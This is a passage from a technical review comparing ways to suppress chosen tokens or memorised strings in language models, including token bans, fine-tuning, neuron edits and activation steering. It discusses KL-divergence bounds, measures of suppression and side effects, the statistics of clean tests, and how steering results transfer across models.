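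Azizi and colleagues' experiments show that a small KL limit per token can still allow a large change in whole answers. They steered reasoning models towards shorter solutions, aiming to keep KL(before, after) below 0.001 nats per token. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average solution to a competition problem shrank from 3,984 to 1,543 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 89%. Over 4,000 tokens, this limit allows a total of 4 nats, so a kind of answer the model always gave could fall to about 2% of its answers.

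They added their vector in a middle layer, where a bound also has to cover everything the later layers do in response. If $J$ is the Jacobian from the edited layer to the logits, $a$ is now the length of $Jv$ for a steering vector $v$ of length 1, and $L$ limits how quickly $J$ changes along the way, their bound for strength $\gamma$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{before}, \text{after}) \le \tfrac{1}{4}\left(a \gamma + \tfrac{1}{2} L \gamma^2\right)^2 .$$

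With $L = 0$, this is the quarter bound for an edit whose effect on the logits is exactly linear. The true values of $a$ and $L$ depend on the text, and nobody can check every text, so Azizi and colleagues estimated them from 50 hidden states, using the median for $a$ and the 95th percentile for $L$. About half of the states therefore had a larger $a$ than the one in the formula, which makes the chosen strength a sensible estimate but not a guarantee. In a test with one model, accuracy began to fall close to this strength. The derivation also covers only a single edited state, whereas attention lets later positions depend on all the earlier edited ones.

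The shared form also applies to earlier layers, in the same approximate way. If $J$ is now the Jacobian from the edited layer to the final state, the target's vector becomes $J^\top w_t$ and the Fisher matrix becomes $J^\top F J$. *FishBack* and *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* both describe this. The direction that the Jacobian lens assigns to a token is the average of $J^\top w_t$ over many texts. Removing that direction corresponds to choosing the identity matrix for $M$, which penalizes all changes of equal length equally.

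## What the cases share and where they differ

Guaranteed limits on KL divergence exist only for edits made after the last layer, and these limits are often very loose. For most edits, testing is the only way to find side effects, and the tests differ greatly between studies of the main methods.

In the table below, the rows for the token ban, the backtracking sampler and FTPO describe experiments by Paech and colleagues. The row for Jacobian-lens directions describes *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. MISVO is the method with a Fisher penalty proposed by Entesari and colleagues. Each of the other three rows describes the study that introduced the method.

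| Method | What it edits | Access needed | Does the effect depend on context? | Measure of suppression | Side effects tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ban | Output scores | A setting for logit biases | No | Frequency of banned phrases in stories | Rated story quality, stories that require a banned phrase | Human ratings, text other than fiction |
| Backtracking sampler | Output scores where a banned phrase began | Token probabilities, restarting from an earlier token | Yes, it acts only on complete phrases | Frequency of banned phrases in stories | Rated story quality, stories that require a banned phrase, speed | Human ratings, text other than fiction |
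| FTPO | Weights, by training | Weights, gradients, training examples | Yes, as learned from the examples | Frequency of banned phrases in stories | Rated story quality, stories that require a banned phrase, vocabulary, knowledge and mathematics questions | Human ratings, writing other than fiction |
| REVS | Output vectors of many neurons | Weights, the string to remove | Partly, through the neurons' activations | Rank of the target tokens, also in middle layers | Similar memorised strings, knowledge and mathematics questions | Harmless uses of the same tokens, languages other than English |
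| Output Vector Editing | Output vectors of a few neurons | Weights, the passage and its prefix | Partly, through the neurons' activations | Whether any of 21 outputs resembles the passage | Contexts that need the same token, KL on random text, perplexity, three sets of questions, 100 edits in a row | Paraphrased prompts, human ratings |
| EMBER | Input vectors of a concept's tokens | Weights, sentences about the concept | Only on whether the text contains an edited token | Questions about the concept, before and after relearning | Questions on similar topics, general knowledge, fluency, edited tokens in neutral prompts | Probability of the tokens themselves, other languages |
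| Removing Jacobian-lens directions | Hidden states in middle layers | Weights, control while the model runs | Yes, it removes only what is present | Changes in the model's answers | 14 tasks, agreement with the original predictions on ordinary text, writing style | Removing one chosen word throughout ordinary text |
| MISVO | Final hidden state | Weights, control while the model runs | Yes, each position has its own vector | None (it aimed at better answers) | KL on 100 prompts | Suppressing a chosen word |

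Nearly every study included a broad measure such as a benchmark or a quality rating. Fewer checked whether the model could still use the suppressed words where they were appropriate. To test this, Paech and colleagues requested banned phrases, Hakimi and colleagues found ordinary sentences that needed the suppressed token, and Suslik and colleagues wrote neutral prompts around the token.

The table leaves out the results because the scores measure different things. FTPO's 92% is the drop in how often phrases appeared in stories by Gemma 3, while REVS's 78% for web addresses is a score based on token ranks in Llama 3 8B. These numbers can't show which method would better suppress the same word in the same model. The amount of editing also differs. REVS removed 50 email addresses, 50 web addresses or 100 social security numbers before any test, while Hakimi and colleagues restored the weights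 after every passage in their main comparison.

### Different measures of suppression

The score in *REVS* depends on where a token ranks among the model's 100 most likely next tokens. A token at rank 50 gets half the full score, and any token outside the top 100 gets the full score. Each string has two target tokens, and the string's score is the higher of the two.

A token outside the top 100 can't have a probability above 1%, so a single random sample will rarely reproduce the string. But if the probability is 1% and the model always gets the rest of the string right, someone who draws 100 samples has about a 63% chance of recovering the string at least once.

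Hakimi and colleagues found that the number of attempts can change which method looks better. With greedy decoding alone, OLMo-7B still reproduced 12.6% of the passages after REVS and 14.5% after OVE-MA with a budget of 5. With all 21 outputs, it reproduced 32.0% after REVS and 24.5% after OVE-MA. When the researchers raised the number of outputs to 76 for 100 of the passages, the share reproduced at least once rose from 28% to 42% for REVS and from 25% to 29% for OVE-MA.

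A passage can also disappear because the edit has damaged the model's output. One variant of OVE-MA, which promoted the end-of-text marker, left only 18.1% of the passages recoverable, fewer than the standard version. But the marker appeared within the first 20 tokens in 90% of its greedy outputs, so the model had often stopped writing early. Another variant promoted the second most likely token, and 9% of its outputs repeated a single token at least ten times.

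### What averages hide

Suppose the target token is the correct next token at 1 in 10,000 positions in ordinary text. If the model predicted it correctly at all of these positions before an edit and at none of them afterward, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, for example from 50.00% to 49.99%. Accuracy at those positions alone would fall from 100% to zero.

Perplexity similarly averages the damage over many tokens. The WikiText test that Hakimi and colleagues used has 100 texts of up to 256 tokens each, or at most 25,600 tokens in total. A target this rare would be the correct next token only two or three times in the test.

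KL divergence covers the whole distribution, so it can detect a change even when the most likely token stays the same. Hakimi and colleagues measured KL(before, after) at 20 random positions for each passage. In the example, 20 random positions have a 0.2% chance of including one where the target is the right word.

A small average KL can also result from either tiny changes everywhere or a large change in a few contexts. For OVE-MA with a budget of 5, the average was about 0.0004 nats. An edit that changed every prediction by this amount would do almost no harm, but an edit that lowered the right token from 90% to 1% in one context out of 10,000 and left all others unchanged would have nearly the same average.

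KL on random text can't replace a test of the target token. The variant that promoted the end marker had about seven times the standard version's KL on random text, but it damaged fewer than half as many contexts that needed that token (8.8% compared with 19.3%).

The off-target KL in *FishBack* counts every drop in the target as intended, including drops where the target is the right word. A pure penalty could ruin the predictions in all those contexts and still score zero. Nguyen and colleagues' definition of collateral damage has the same gap, because it covers only features other than the target.

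Benchmarks can also miss damage because many questions don't require the model to write the affected tokens. For instance, removing Jacobian-lens directions hardly changed multiple-choice scores but nearly eliminated correct answers to questions with an unstated intermediate step.

*REVS* provides an even clearer example. It also tested an earlier editing method called Max-Entropy. After Max-Entropy edits to social security numbers in Llama 3 8B, the model reproduced only 1.4% of the similar numbers it was supposed to keep, yet its MMLU score barely changed, from 61.05% to 61.06%. The REVS method preserved 82% of similar social security numbers, 66% of similar email addresses and 31% of similar web addresses, and MMLU changed by at most 0.4 points each time. The researchers had tuned the method on social security numbers and email addresses and reused the email settings for web addresses,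 which may explain part of the difference.

A benchmark is more useful for detecting side effects when its answers depend on the same kind of token as the ones being suppressed. After REVS removed social security numbers from a model, the model's score on the mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 47.8% to 44.2%. The researchers suggest this happened partly because the targets were numbers.

### Tests aimed at the target

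A test on similar strings checks for damage where it is likely to occur. It counts a string as lost if even one token changes, so it can't distinguish a small error from a completely different answer. It also covers only text that resembles the target, so it wouldn't show if the model could no longer produce a fragment of a deleted email address in ordinary sentences.

Hakimi and colleagues looked for such damage in a pool of about 30,000 sentences from books and web pages. For each target token, they kept up to 20 positions where the token was correct and the unedited model gave it its highest probabilities. They counted only the positions where the model had ranked the token first, and they defined damage as the token losing first place after an edit.

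This test can understate the damage. A fall in the right token's probability from 90% to 51% doesn't count, although the model would then write the wrong token about half the time under random sampling. The test also leaves out contexts where the right token was a close second, and it over-represents positions where the model was most confident, which are probably the hardest to disturb.

The comparison by Hakimi and colleagues probably makes REVS look less damaging relative to OVE-MA than it is. They tested all methods on the same contexts, which covered every token that any of the methods had targeted. OVE-MA can target several tokens in a passage, but REVS targeted only one per passage in this comparison, instead of the two rarest as in its original form. Some of the contexts therefore involved tokens that REVS had never tried to suppress.

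Suslik and colleagues compared whole answers to neutral prompts, which can reveal a change in meaning that leaves the text fluent. When asked to define romance, the unedited Llama model described an emotion, but after they erased Valentine's Day from it, it described a musical style. A fluency rating or a check of whether the word still appeared would have missed this.

Quality ratings can detect repetition, broken grammar and incoherence, which single-token tests don't measure. They are less suited to detecting false statements in well-written answers or rare words that the model now avoids. Paech and colleagues got comparable results on a second set of writing prompts, but language models rated those stories too.

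Tests of single edits miss damage that builds up. After Hakimi and colleagues edited OLMo-7B for many passages in a row, they recorded these average increases in perplexity over three runs:

| Passages edited | OVE-MA, budget of 5 | REVS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 52.88 | 2.10 |

Someone who stopped testing after 50 passages would have seen no sign of the collapse. The researchers took no measurements between 50 and 100, so we don't know when it began. Because they didn't repeat the same-token test during these runs, it is also unclear how many harmless contexts 100 edits damage together, even for REVS, which kept perplexity low.

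Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safety behaviour, so tests for side effects should include safety tests.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose someone tests an edit in $n$ independent contexts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1 - f)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

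$$(1 - f)^n = 0.05 , \qquad f \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If the edit is tested in 300 contexts without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. If it fails in one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 contexts without a failure.

The choice of contexts matters as much as their number. In the earlier example, 300 random positions have a 3% chance of including one where the target is the right word. If the target is the right word in all 300, finding no damage limits the damage rate to about 1% of such contexts. Since these contexts make up 1 in 10,000 positions, the damage affects at most about one position in a million. Measuring damage to other tokens requires a separate test.

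The limit applies only to text like the sample, so clean results on books and web pages don't extend to computer code or another language. They also don't cover a user who searches for prompts that make the edit fail, because such prompts aren't a random sample.

The contexts must also be independent. Twenty positions from one document provide less evidence than twenty from different documents. The same-token test on OLMo-7B used 35,065 passage-context pairs, but the same sentence could appear in several of them. Dividing 3 by 35,065 would therefore give too low a limit, even if no pair had failed.

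Finally, the limit doesn't hold if someone adjusts an edit until it passes on a set of contexts and then reports the result on those same contexts, so the reported result has to come from new contexts. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that their suppression results have a similar problem, because they used 240 of the 634 passages while developing the method.

### The same steering method in different models

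Results from one model may not apply to another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

The DoLa method is meant to make answers more accurate. It uses the logit lens to read a prediction at an earlier layer and compares it with the final prediction. Among the tokens that are reasonably likely in the final prediction, it favours those whose probability has grown most since the earlier layer and lowers those that were already likely at that layer. The original DoLa study tested only first-generation Llama models.

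Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models. The table shows accuracy for six of them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with the best settings found for each model:

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% |

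Part of the benefit reported in the original study came from a calculation error. The study skipped the final softmax, so the length of an answer could affect its score. On another TruthfulQA measure, it reported that Llama 7B's score rose from 41% to 64%. With the softmax included, the score rose only to 52%.

DoLa assumes that factual answers gain probability gradually in the later layers. Da Silva and colleagues tested this with the logit lens and found that right and wrong answers both stayed improbable for many layers, then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing the final prediction with an earlier one therefore did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

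The other two methods turn prompts with worked examples into a vector, which is supposed to make the model perform the same task without the examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. Researchers add it to the hidden state, whereas a task vector replaces the hidden state. Da Silva and colleagues tested the methods on 11 tasks, such as finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words, and tried every layer of each model. Performance still varied greatly between model families and sizes.

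None of these experiments suppressed a chosen word, and they measured the intended effect but not the side effects. But methods that suppress a word through hidden states also depend on how a particular model represents that word. The main experiments with Jacobian-lens directions used Claude models, and the attempt to remove false answers used only Minerva-7B. Anyone applying these methods to another model would have to test both the suppression and the side effects again.
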